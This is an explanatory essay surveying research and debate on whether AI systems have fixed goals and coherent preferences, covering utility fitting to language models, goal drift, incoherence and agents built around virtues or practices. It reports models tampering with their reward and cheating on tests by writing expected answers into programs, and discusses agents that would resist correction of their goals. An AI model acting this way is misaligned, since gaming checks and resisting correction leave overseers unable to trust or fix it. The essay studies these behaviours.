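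Turner still expects ordinary training not to produce reward optimizers. Researchers at Anthropic gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward, and it changed the reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Models much more often cheat on the task itself, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner doesn't count this as evidence that they want reward, since a model that only wanted to pass the tests would do the same. He says he would be wrong if a model, after standard training, chose a higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, and interfered with the reward signal to get it.

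Ngo thinks even a model that wanted reward might not keep that goal. After training ends, there may be no reward to get, and it is unclear what wanting it would then mean. A model that systematized its values would tend to replace reward with something it could pursue anywhere, such as a change in the outside world. That goal would be more open-ended than any it had in training. Nobody has yet observed a model going through this whole process, although researchers have measured whether language models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable.

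## Do people and trained AI models have coherent, stable preferences?

Experiments can show whether people and current AI models have complete, consistent preferences and a fixed goal, but not what later agents must be like. Even if every current model had gaps in its preferences, further training might close them.

### People who decline to choose

Completeness is hard to test in people because most experiments make them choose. Someone who can't compare two gambles still picks one, and the researcher records a preference. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people decline to choose without losing money for it. More than 1,300 subjects compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on some future date. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't.

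For each pair of gambles, a subject could prefer either one, call them equally good, or say she didn't know. The researchers used her rankings to estimate her preferences, predicted her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that prediction. They left out pairs she declined to rank, so she had a reason to answer when she knew and no reason to guess.

In the main sample, 39% of subjects declined to rank at least one pair. Subjects declined in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who declined at least once did so in about 7% of theirs. These answers don't look careless, since people took longest over them. People seem to have declined mostly because they didn't know how much risk they wanted to take. Uncertainty about the dictionary was not the main reason. Among subjects who were unsure of the odds, 43% declined at least once, compared with 36% of those who were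 sure, and telling people the exact odds made almost no difference. When the researchers made the gambles more complicated and ambiguous, 76% of subjects declined at least once.

When the same subjects had to choose between the same pairs without the option of declining or calling a tie, they violated transitivity far more often. The pairs they had declined to rank or called equal account for about a third of the violations. So an experiment that forces people to choose can make them look more inconsistent than they are.

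Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for reversals, in which a subject strictly preferred one gamble when she could decline to rank the pair, but picked the other when she had to choose. They count a reversal as a sign of a gap in her preferences that she didn't report, and 95% of subjects reversed at least once. Only 2% neither reversed a preference nor declined to rank a pair, so the paper reports incomplete preferences in "up to 98%" of subjects.

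That figure counts anyone who reversed even once, and people make mistakes. Someone who accidentally picks the wrong gamble one time in twenty has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 pairs. In favor of Nielsen and Rigotti's reading, the pairs that people most often reversed were also the ones that other people most often declined to rank. But people probably make more mistakes on hard pairs too, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that errors or changeable tastes could explain some of the reversals.

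The 39% figure is safer, and it is probably low because the gambles were simple and the sums small. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices still approximate people's tastes fairly well in experiments as simple as theirs. An official who has to compare literacy with longer lives has a much harder problem. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two other experiments, by Cettolin and Riedl, in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

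### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of this kind on language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options, so they could measure how often the model chose each one.

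They then fitted a utility function that allows for this variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and the model's utility for it varies around the average from one occasion to the next, with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is one unit higher on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the function also predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, a single list of numbers summarizes the model's preferences well.

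They tested 23 models, the newest from December 2024, and the fit improved as the models got larger. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all trios of outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average of its prizes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires.

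To find out whether the models act on these preferences, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a perfect maximizer would do so every time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the utilities play a role in the models' choices, but the researchers didn't alter that activity to see whether the choices changed, a test that Mini and colleagues did run on their maze network.

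The evidence is mixed on whether the goals are fixed. The researchers asked models to rank futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models tended to dislike the bigger flips more, much as Omohundro would have predicted, but this doesn't show that they would resist a change. The models' preferences were also fairly easy to change. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, initially agreed with the majority of a simulated citizens' assembly on 73.2% of questions. After a short round of training on the assembly's votes, it agreed on 90.6% of questions it hadn't seen in training.

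The models' choices about time fit a fixed goal less well. The researchers offered $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later, and GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On one such curve, a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.2n) of its face value. An agent with this curve values $1,150 next month at $958, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,150 is worth $319, so the agent prefers to wait. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones, so in this respect the larger models looked less like agents with a fixed ranking.

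### What a forced choice can't record

The main experiment could not record a preferential gap because the models could answer only A or B. Mazeika and colleagues did consider what a model does when it has no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. They concluded that models express indifference by always picking A. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50-50 split, and doing this made the utility functions fit better.

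But a gap would also produce a 50-50 split. A small improvement to one option would distinguish a gap from indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would have a gap. The changes to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large for this test, since a big enough improvement can also end a gap.

A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, because this kind of utility function can imitate a gap by giving an option a large variance. Suppose that, for the woman who can't compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album, the egg has an average utility of 0 and the egg with a dollar has 0.2, each with a variance of 0.005, while the album has an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The formula then predicts that she will choose the egg with the dollar over the plain egg 98% of the time, but over the album only 54%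 of the time. Someone with a gap might choose that way, yet the function gives every option a number. The imitation would fail if the album also came in slightly better and worse versions and she reliably chose the better ones, because the large variance would make the formula predict nearly even choices between them.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. It does show that large models less often answer "A" regardless of the options, but the experiment can't show whether they have gaps in their preferences in the remaining cases. The experiments that trained models to choose at random between lives of different lengths came closer to testing this, because they checked whether a small improvement changed the choice.

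Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such preferences remain when the model can decline to choose. The researchers asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale where every point favored one country or the other, GPT-4o again valued some countries' lives more than others'. When they added "No preference" in the middle of the scale, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons.

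They conclude that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly, and they think the pattern of its forced choices reveals biases that the denial hides. Neither experiment settles which view is right. Training may have taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal, which would make its neutral answers a poor guide to its behavior. But the forced choices might just as well reflect a slight bias that affects its answer only when it has no other basis for choosing. Human lives are also a special topic, so GPT-4o might be neutral about them but not about the kayak. "No preference" could also mean either indifference or a gap in its preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects could report the two separately, but GPT-4o could not.

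### Answers that change with the format

Khan and her colleagues also gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations. Random sampling doesn't explain the shifts, because the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer.

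In another test, the models rated pairs of job applicants' cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed. When the letters differed in how far ahead the applicant seemed to think, the ratings changed greatly if the models had to give reasons first. They also changed if the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. When the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy, giving reasons first made almost no difference.

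This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who checked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for the same problem. They translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities from all these versions correlated strongly.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers about outcomes that range from receiving $10 to a devastating asteroid impact. Two rankings of such a list can correlate strongly and still disagree about most pairs of outcomes that are close in value. Khan and her colleagues looked at individual answers to questions on which reasonable people differ, where a small push can change the answer. Mazeika and colleagues also gave the model only two options in every variation, so they couldn't have detected the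 effect of adding a third. The models of 2024 therefore seem to have had fairly stable preferences between very different outcomes and unstable ones between outcomes that were close or hard to compare, and much the same could be said of people.

Preferences can also depend on the character a model is playing. According to Li, a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues found that models' values were structured like human values only when the prompt gave the model a personality.

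### Consistent and random errors

An agent might have consistent preferences and still act erratically. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in a blog post that people who fear superintelligent machines assume the machines will be "supercoherent", even though humans, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. He had one group rank animals, famous humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group considered more intelligent.

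Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average:

error = bias² + variance

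error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half averages 13, so its bias squared is 9, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The two models are wrong by similar amounts, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction, as an agent with the wrong goal would be.

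The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models' errors were more random when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random. Length still may not be the cause, because some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible, whoever is reasoning.

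The effect of model size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy general-knowledge questions were less random. On the hardest questions, the randomness stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

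*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, objects that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the definition of incoherence, under which a model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They had measured only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, not how rare errors are or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. Hägele and colleagues' later summary describes the result about long tasks as their most robust finding and the relationship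 with size as inconsistent.

RobertM's objection to the definition seems right, and it limits what the measure can show about goals. An agent that makes one random slip in a thousand could pursue a bad goal very effectively. The measure also requires a correct answer, so it can't detect a goal that the testers don't know about. And some agents, such as quantilizers, vary by design.

The result about long tasks is still a reason to doubt that the models of 2025 reliably picked the best option in such tasks. But averaging may remove much of that randomness. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

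### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Other researchers have tested whether a model keeps a goal that someone gives it. In their *Technical Report* (2025) on "goal drift", Arike and colleagues had models trade stocks in a simulation for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while messages and events pushed them towards a different goal. All the models drifted to some extent, and the researchers found evidence that this was partly because models increasingly repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

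Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each had to make as much money as possible for a fictional hedge fund, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions instead. The drift score was in effect the share of the money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

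The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, usually drifted further from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to making money. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps cutting emissions as a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from this within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the stocks they already held.

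That looks more like doing the task badly than pursuing a different goal. Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the prompt left out this instruction, GPT-5-mini did much worse, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions.

In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the test by continuing to pursue profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that failed seem to have been influenced more by their own past actions than by their instructions, so a goal that looks stable may only be a model continuing what it was already doing.

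Drift may not grow without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models' behavior with a reference model's over many turns of conversation. It found that the difference levelled off and that reminding the models of their goal reduced it.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) looked for a change from pursuing a limited goal to pursuing an unlimited one. In some tasks, a model had to keep several quantities near their targets, and too much was bad. In others, it had to balance several goals that had no upper limit. Over long runs, models sometimes stopped balancing and began to pursue a single quantity without limit. They did this at different points, but usually behaved similarly afterwards.

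This resembles the change that Armstrong feared in satisficers, but the model may not be maximizing to reach its target. A language model that has just increased something ten times in a row may do so again because it is repeating a pattern, as in Arike and colleagues' experiments. One could test this by waiting until the model has begun to maximize, then putting it in a new situation where it has no pattern to repeat, and seeing whether it still pursues the same quantity.

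The newest model in these studies, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025, so the figures don't cover models released in 2026. The figures also concern goals given in a prompt. A model that drops such a goal may still have a more lasting tendency, such as doing whatever its context suggests an assistant would do.

### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

All these experiments depend on researchers being able to tell which goal an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that researchers can't do this objectively. They point to the mazes without cheese, the difficulty of telling one goal from a slightly more specific one, and the problem of agents that respond to each other.

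Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and each can smell it and watch the other. If the first mouse walks away from the smell, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the first faces the same problem in reading the second. To score how well either mouse pursues the cheese, a researcher has to know its best strategy, and the work needed to find that strategy can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that AI systems mostly act among people and other AI systems, so the case of one mouse in a maze is unusual.

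Looking inside a model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Xu and Rivera's method trains a classifier to recognize goal-directed models from their internal activity, but its designers first have to decide which examples count as goal-directed. They also still have to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

These difficulties are real, but they don't show that the measurements are subjective. A score for goal-directedness is relative to a stated goal and set of possible actions, so two researchers who state the same goal and actions will get the same score. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but we can still measure it. The example of the two mice shows that a score may be too hard to calculate exactly, but so are many quantities that scientists estimate. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that the lack of a measurement for something is not evidence that it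 is absent.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a partial remedy for the edge cases, in which they first measure what an agent can do, then how much of that ability it uses for a given task. A stone can't move, so we can't infer anything about what it wants from its failure to reach the cheese.

Experiments can often distinguish between similar goals, as moving the cheese did for Mini and colleagues' maze network. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but many of them don't matter. If researchers worry that a model will stop its operators from getting access to it, they can test whether it does so on one server or on all of them, without also testing whether its behavior depends on the day of the week.

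The hardest part of the argument to answer is that someone has to list the goals first. The utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o covers only the outcomes on their list, so their method would have missed any preference the model had about anything else.

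## What would an agent without fixed goals look like?

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many people expect an advanced AI to have flexible abilities but a fixed final goal. They imagine a machine that can learn chemistry, rewrite its own code and revise all its beliefs, but whose goal never changes. Human goals, however, change through experience. A teenager might take up the guitar to impress someone, come to love the music, and give up her planned career for it, without having any higher goal that required the change.

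### Why an agent might protect its goal

The standard answer, which Omohundro and Ngo also gave, is that a capable agent would prevent such changes. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers adopting a different goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that the machine would still be deciding by its present goal, so it would choose whichever goal leads to the most paperclips. That is probably the goal it already has.

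Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed mathematically, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that whether an agent would change its own goals depends on how it judges its future. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give every situation a perfect score. Suppose the program has ten games left and its original utility function gives 1 point for each win. It expects to win five games if it keeps that function, but only one if it rewrites it. The table compares the three kinds of agent they define.

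| Agent | How it judges the future | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it rewrites its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, overlooking that the rewrite would change how it plays | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how it would play | 5 | 1 |

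The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results.

So the standard answer is right about realistic agents. But a realistic agent already judges its whole future by one utility function, and nostalgebraist's question was why a machine should be like that. The teenager doesn't rank all her possible futures by what she wants at fifteen. The proof shows why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why we should expect an agent to have one. It also gives designers a reason to avoid realistic agents. As Everitt and colleagues note, such an agent will resist correction if its goal is wrong. If its designers wanted it to keep learning what people value, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

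Another defense keeps the goal fixed by redescribing it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an AI that makes paperclips but switches when it finds a worthier goal. The paper argues that the AI never had the goal of making paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. No change of mind could count against this defense, because any change can be redescribed in the same way. The guitarist, for example, would always have had the goal of wanting one thing at fifteen and another at twenty-five.

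Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goal. The agent is still pursuing the goal until it gives it up, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing at anything it wants.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she gives up something she needs to get a blue wall while she still wants one.

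The critic seems right about Marian, because she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. But someone who wants a second helping of dinner doesn't mind losing her appetite before it arrives. An agent whose goals were all like this would have no reason to protect them. Another commenter doubted that anyone knows how to specify such an agent. The obvious method, having it maximize the sum of whatever it values at each moment, produces the hedonistic agent, which would rewrite its goals to make them easy to achieve.

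### Acting without a goal

Shah argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that a program doesn't need a goal in order to act. It can choose actions without searching through the options and rating their consequences. He suggests three models for future AI:

- An assistant that follows instructions with common sense. It wouldn't stop its user from giving it a new task, even though a new task would keep it from finishing the current one.
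- A corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from people.
- A collection of services that each work for a limited time. One might spend an hour making a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and then leave instructions for its successor.

Shah admits that all three have versions that optimize for a single goal. For example, the assistant's goal could be to follow orders without doing anything people would call crazy, and the services could maximize their total reward over all time. He doesn't want those versions, because a slightly wrong goal could then be disastrous.

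A service that counts only the reward from its own hour has no reason to make next week's work easier, while one that counts reward over all time does. Shah claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out the versions he wants, not that he knows how to build them.

### Standards for a job

An assistant with common sense needs some way to tell which actions are sensible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that it learn the standards for its job. They reject three assumptions they find throughout AI alignment: that preferences adequately describe what people value, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI is aligned if it satisfies the preferences of one or more people.

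They object to the first assumption because a preference records which option someone ranks higher but not why. A person may also lack a preference altogether. For example, she might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. Her values may be incommensurable, meaning she has no common scale for comparing them. In that case, no utility function fits her preferences.

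Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore divide a decision into three steps. The person judges the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The second step is usually easy when she is buying groceries, because she knows roughly how much she would pay for better quality. The researchers accept that a scoring function works well enough for such narrow tasks.

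But giving a general assistant a separate scoring function for each task doesn't solve the problem. If it adds up its scores across tasks, it has a single utility function again. If it expected to score 0.9 for correcting spelling and 0.4 for helping with a difficult proof, it would raise its total score by persuading its user to ask for spelling corrections instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a remedy based on Thornley's idea for shutdown. The assistant would have complete preferences about how to carry out any given series of tasks, but a preferential gap between any two different series. It would then have no reason to steer the user from one to the other. They say it is still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

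Their main proposal is to replace preferences with standards for an AI system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should be like a good human assistant, who doesn't assume she knows what someone wants or pretend to know the right answer to a hard choice. She lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others on the person's behalf. The people affected by an AI system would negotiate its standards, which the researchers think would be easier than agreeing on one ranking of all outcomes.

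These standards could easily become a new objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to teach them with existing methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, so training would still maximize a score. The trained model need not, as Turner argued about reward. But if the assistant tried to maximize the total good assistance it gave, it would again have a reason to look for users who are easy to help. If it also judged the future by its present standard, it would resist attempts to renegotiate that standard, just as the realistic chess program would resist a new goal.

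But a standard can also work as a limit. A driver obeys traffic laws on whatever trip she is making, but she doesn't take a longer route to stop at more red lights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they argue that following a limited set of constraints takes less computation than inferring everyone's preferences. Traffic laws don't determine where the driver goes, and an agent that treats standards as limits likewise still needs a goal. For an assistant, that goal can come from the user's request and change with each new one.

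### Doing mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer, who also worked on the maze network study, makes a more radical proposal in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). He argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. People instead act within practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, and taking part in it well helps sustain and develop it.

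His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics. A piece of mathematics can be good in some ways, such as having an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear explanation, but not in others. But Tao observes that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in other ways. The best work is also part of a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and leads to later ones.

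Grietzer thinks it would be misleading to divide this description into a goal, such as having as much good mathematics as possible, and a theory about how to achieve it. A tendency to produce more good mathematics, he argues, is part of what makes the work good. He compares this to a tiger's health, because part of being healthy now is tending to be healthy in five minutes.

Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly." A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. A government that used a secret police force to protect democracy would violate the formula. It would also be taking a risk. If it gave the police more money whenever they reported finding an enemy of democracy, the police might grow powerful enough to distort the government's aims.

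The formula also makes means and ends harder to separate. Suppose we discover that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Grietzer takes this as evidence that freedom is valuable in itself, because it supports other good things. Someone looking for a short list of ultimate values might instead conclude that freedom is only a means to health and comfort, and that people who also value it for its own sake are counting it twice. Grietzer thinks his view explains why people who defend quantum physics mention its technological uses without meaning that only those uses matter.

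### Is this still maximizing?

Grietzer's definition sounds a lot like maximization. He writes that deliberation within a practice seeks to "optimize aggregate action-scores specifically via high-scoring action." For virtues such as kindness he describes a calculation, which we can write as

f(kindness of this action) + g(expected total kindness of the agent's future actions).

The agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can be at most 10 and g at most 3, and the agent has three options:

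- A kind act with little effect on the future scores 9 + 1 = 10.
- A slightly less kind act that will help the agent be kinder later scores 8 + 2.5 = 10.5.
- A cruel act that will make the agent enormously kinder later scores 2 + 3 = 5.

The agent chooses the second. It would refuse the cruel act even if the later benefit were a million times larger, because g can't exceed 3. An agent that maximized its total kindness would choose the cruel act.

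Grietzer's agent scores every action it considers and picks the one with the highest total, so it still uses two parts of the maximizing model. In a note, he concedes that one may still be able to describe such agents as expected utility maximizers, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. The twitching robot can also be redescribed as a maximizer, but Grietzer's agent would actually use the formula to choose. The claim that rational people don't have goals is therefore too strong. Grietzer actually rejects having goals whose value is separate from how one pursues them.

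The main difference from the standard model is that value lies in actions as well as outcomes. In one of Grietzer's examples, a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Long division would then do more for the future of mathematics than any theorem, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics. Grietzer thinks such conflicts are rare. He argues that a practice can have a meaningful standard of excellence only if, among the actions that belong to it, the best by that standard are usually also roughly the best for its future.

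The formula also gives special weight to whatever the agent is doing now. A cruel act tomorrow affects today's sum only through the total in g, but tomorrow it will be the current action and will count much more. The agent might therefore want its later self to do something that it will refuse to do when the time comes. Grietzer could answer that arranging to be cruel tomorrow is already unkind today, but that answer relies on the kindness score rather than the formula.

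Scores are also hard to compare across practices. The formula doesn't determine how much mathematics is worth giving up for a friendship. Grietzer even thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a universe full of copies of ancient Greek philosophy would be better than one with a single long tradition. A philosopher only has to choose what to contribute to the tradition she is in.

### When the standards change

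The standards of a practice can develop too. Tao says that what counts as good mathematics should depend on the state of the field, and that people should keep debating it. But this raises the same problem as the chess program. If a mathematician judges future work by today's standard, she has a reason to stop the standard from changing. If she judges it by the future standard, the easiest way to ensure excellent work is to persuade everyone to call all work excellent.

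Grietzer thinks that standards should develop through sincere attempts at excellent work. Mathematicians would judge each step by their present standard without deciding in advance where the steps should lead. A campaign to call everything excellent would be bad mathematics by today's standard, but a strange new proof that changes what mathematicians admire might be good. This is a plausible account of how human fields change, and it avoids both of the chess program's problems. But the formula takes the score for each action as given, so it leaves this process out.

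An agent also has to know which actions belong to the practice. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, and perhaps when she picks up her pen, but it's less clear whether she is when she takes the bus to her office. Grietzer asks whether an AI would be doing mathematics if it harvested the Earth for computing power. He thinks supporting activities need standards of their own, but even these aren't enough, because an AI marriage therapist on Mars might support one couple very well and still harvest the Earth to become a better therapist. He therefore relies on virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply to every activity.

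A reader of Grietzer's essay objected that he never asks what excellence would be for a machine. The reader argued that if a machine's nature is to optimize, then under the essay's formula it should optimize optimally, which adds nothing. If people give it human virtues instead, they impose an outside standard on it, which Grietzer warns against doing to a practice. The objection about outside standards would apply to anything developers train a model to do. The objection about optimizing is a problem only if machines are optimizers by nature, and an optimizer may be only one of the things that training can produce.

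### Virtues as a target

*Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 blog post, proposes virtues such as integrity, honor, kindness and dutifulness as the main target for aligning AI. Its author would also want these virtues in a politician. The post argues that an AI with goals for the world has a reason to take power from people who don't share them, that strict rules are safer but too rigid, and that an AI that obeys its users can help them harm others. Virtues are more flexible than rules. For example, an honest person tries to make sure that others understand her correctly, even when she could mislead them without breaking a rule against lying.

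Virtues can become goals too. One commenter suggested giving an AI a utility function over its own traits instead of over the state of the world. Such an AI would have different values but would still be a maximizer. Grietzer warns that an AI maximizing its lifetime transparency might violently remake the world to prevent people from making it less transparent. His formula avoids this by giving more weight to how the AI is acting now.

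Several replies complained that virtues are vague. One commenter asked whom the AI should be kind to and what it should be dutiful to, and pointed out that some kinds of honor lead to killings. Another thought that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. An AI might also reinterpret a situation to suit itself, for example by deciding that an opponent has broken his word, so attacking him is just. Pursuing a virtue too hard can also spoil it, as when courage becomes recklessness.

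The author concedes that virtues give an AI more freedom in making decisions, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. A tester can more easily check whether a model has said something false than whether it tried hard enough to be understood. The author replies that capable AIs will be harder to check anyway. Even so, a target that adds to this difficulty has a disadvantage compared with one that doesn't.

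Another commenter argued that if developers could reliably teach an AI virtues, they could probably also teach it to value what people value, and would no longer need the virtues. Someone replied that virtues may be easier to teach, since people seem to know roughly how to raise virtuous children and can even train dogs to be virtuous. The commenter doubted that people reliably raise virtuous children, and added that children are born with tendencies that an AI lacks.

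People also have to decide which virtues to give the AI. If they choose the ones with the best consequences, they are still judging by outcomes, even if the AI isn't. The author would partly do this, but would also rely on the cultural processes that produced today's virtues and let different people try different virtues in different AIs.

### Steering towards an ideal

Another 2026 post, *On Goal-Models*, proposes replacing the utility function with a goal-model, which represents how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the agent thinks the world is. The author calls the idea "fairly inchoate."

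The post describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep." A utility function can score any possible world, but usually by simple features, such as how much each person consumes. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral includes how all the parts fit together, but she may not be able to say whether she would prefer a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral to a 40% chance of another. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, but she can still work by moving the building closer to her ideal. A guided rocket similarly corrects its course without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be.

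This works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A high school student who wants to run a large company can't get there by small corrections. She first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed, which is much closer to the standard model. The post suggests that even this choice is a kind of steering, because people choose the plans that best fit their identity, such as being a good or successful person.

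A commenter who asked where identities come from was told that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the earliest come from what the brain rewarded. The same reply added that people can endure torture without giving up their identities. If so, a fixed identity may take the place of the fixed goal and be just as hard to change.

Another commenter gave the decision transformer as a working example. This program learns to predict how games unfold. To make it play, someone specifies that the player eventually wins, and the program outputs the move it predicts that player would make. It plays reasonably well, even though it has no utility function or reward function, can't necessarily estimate its chance of winning, and doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win. The goal comes from whoever specifies the result, and they can change it without changing the program.

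### Would such agents survive competition?

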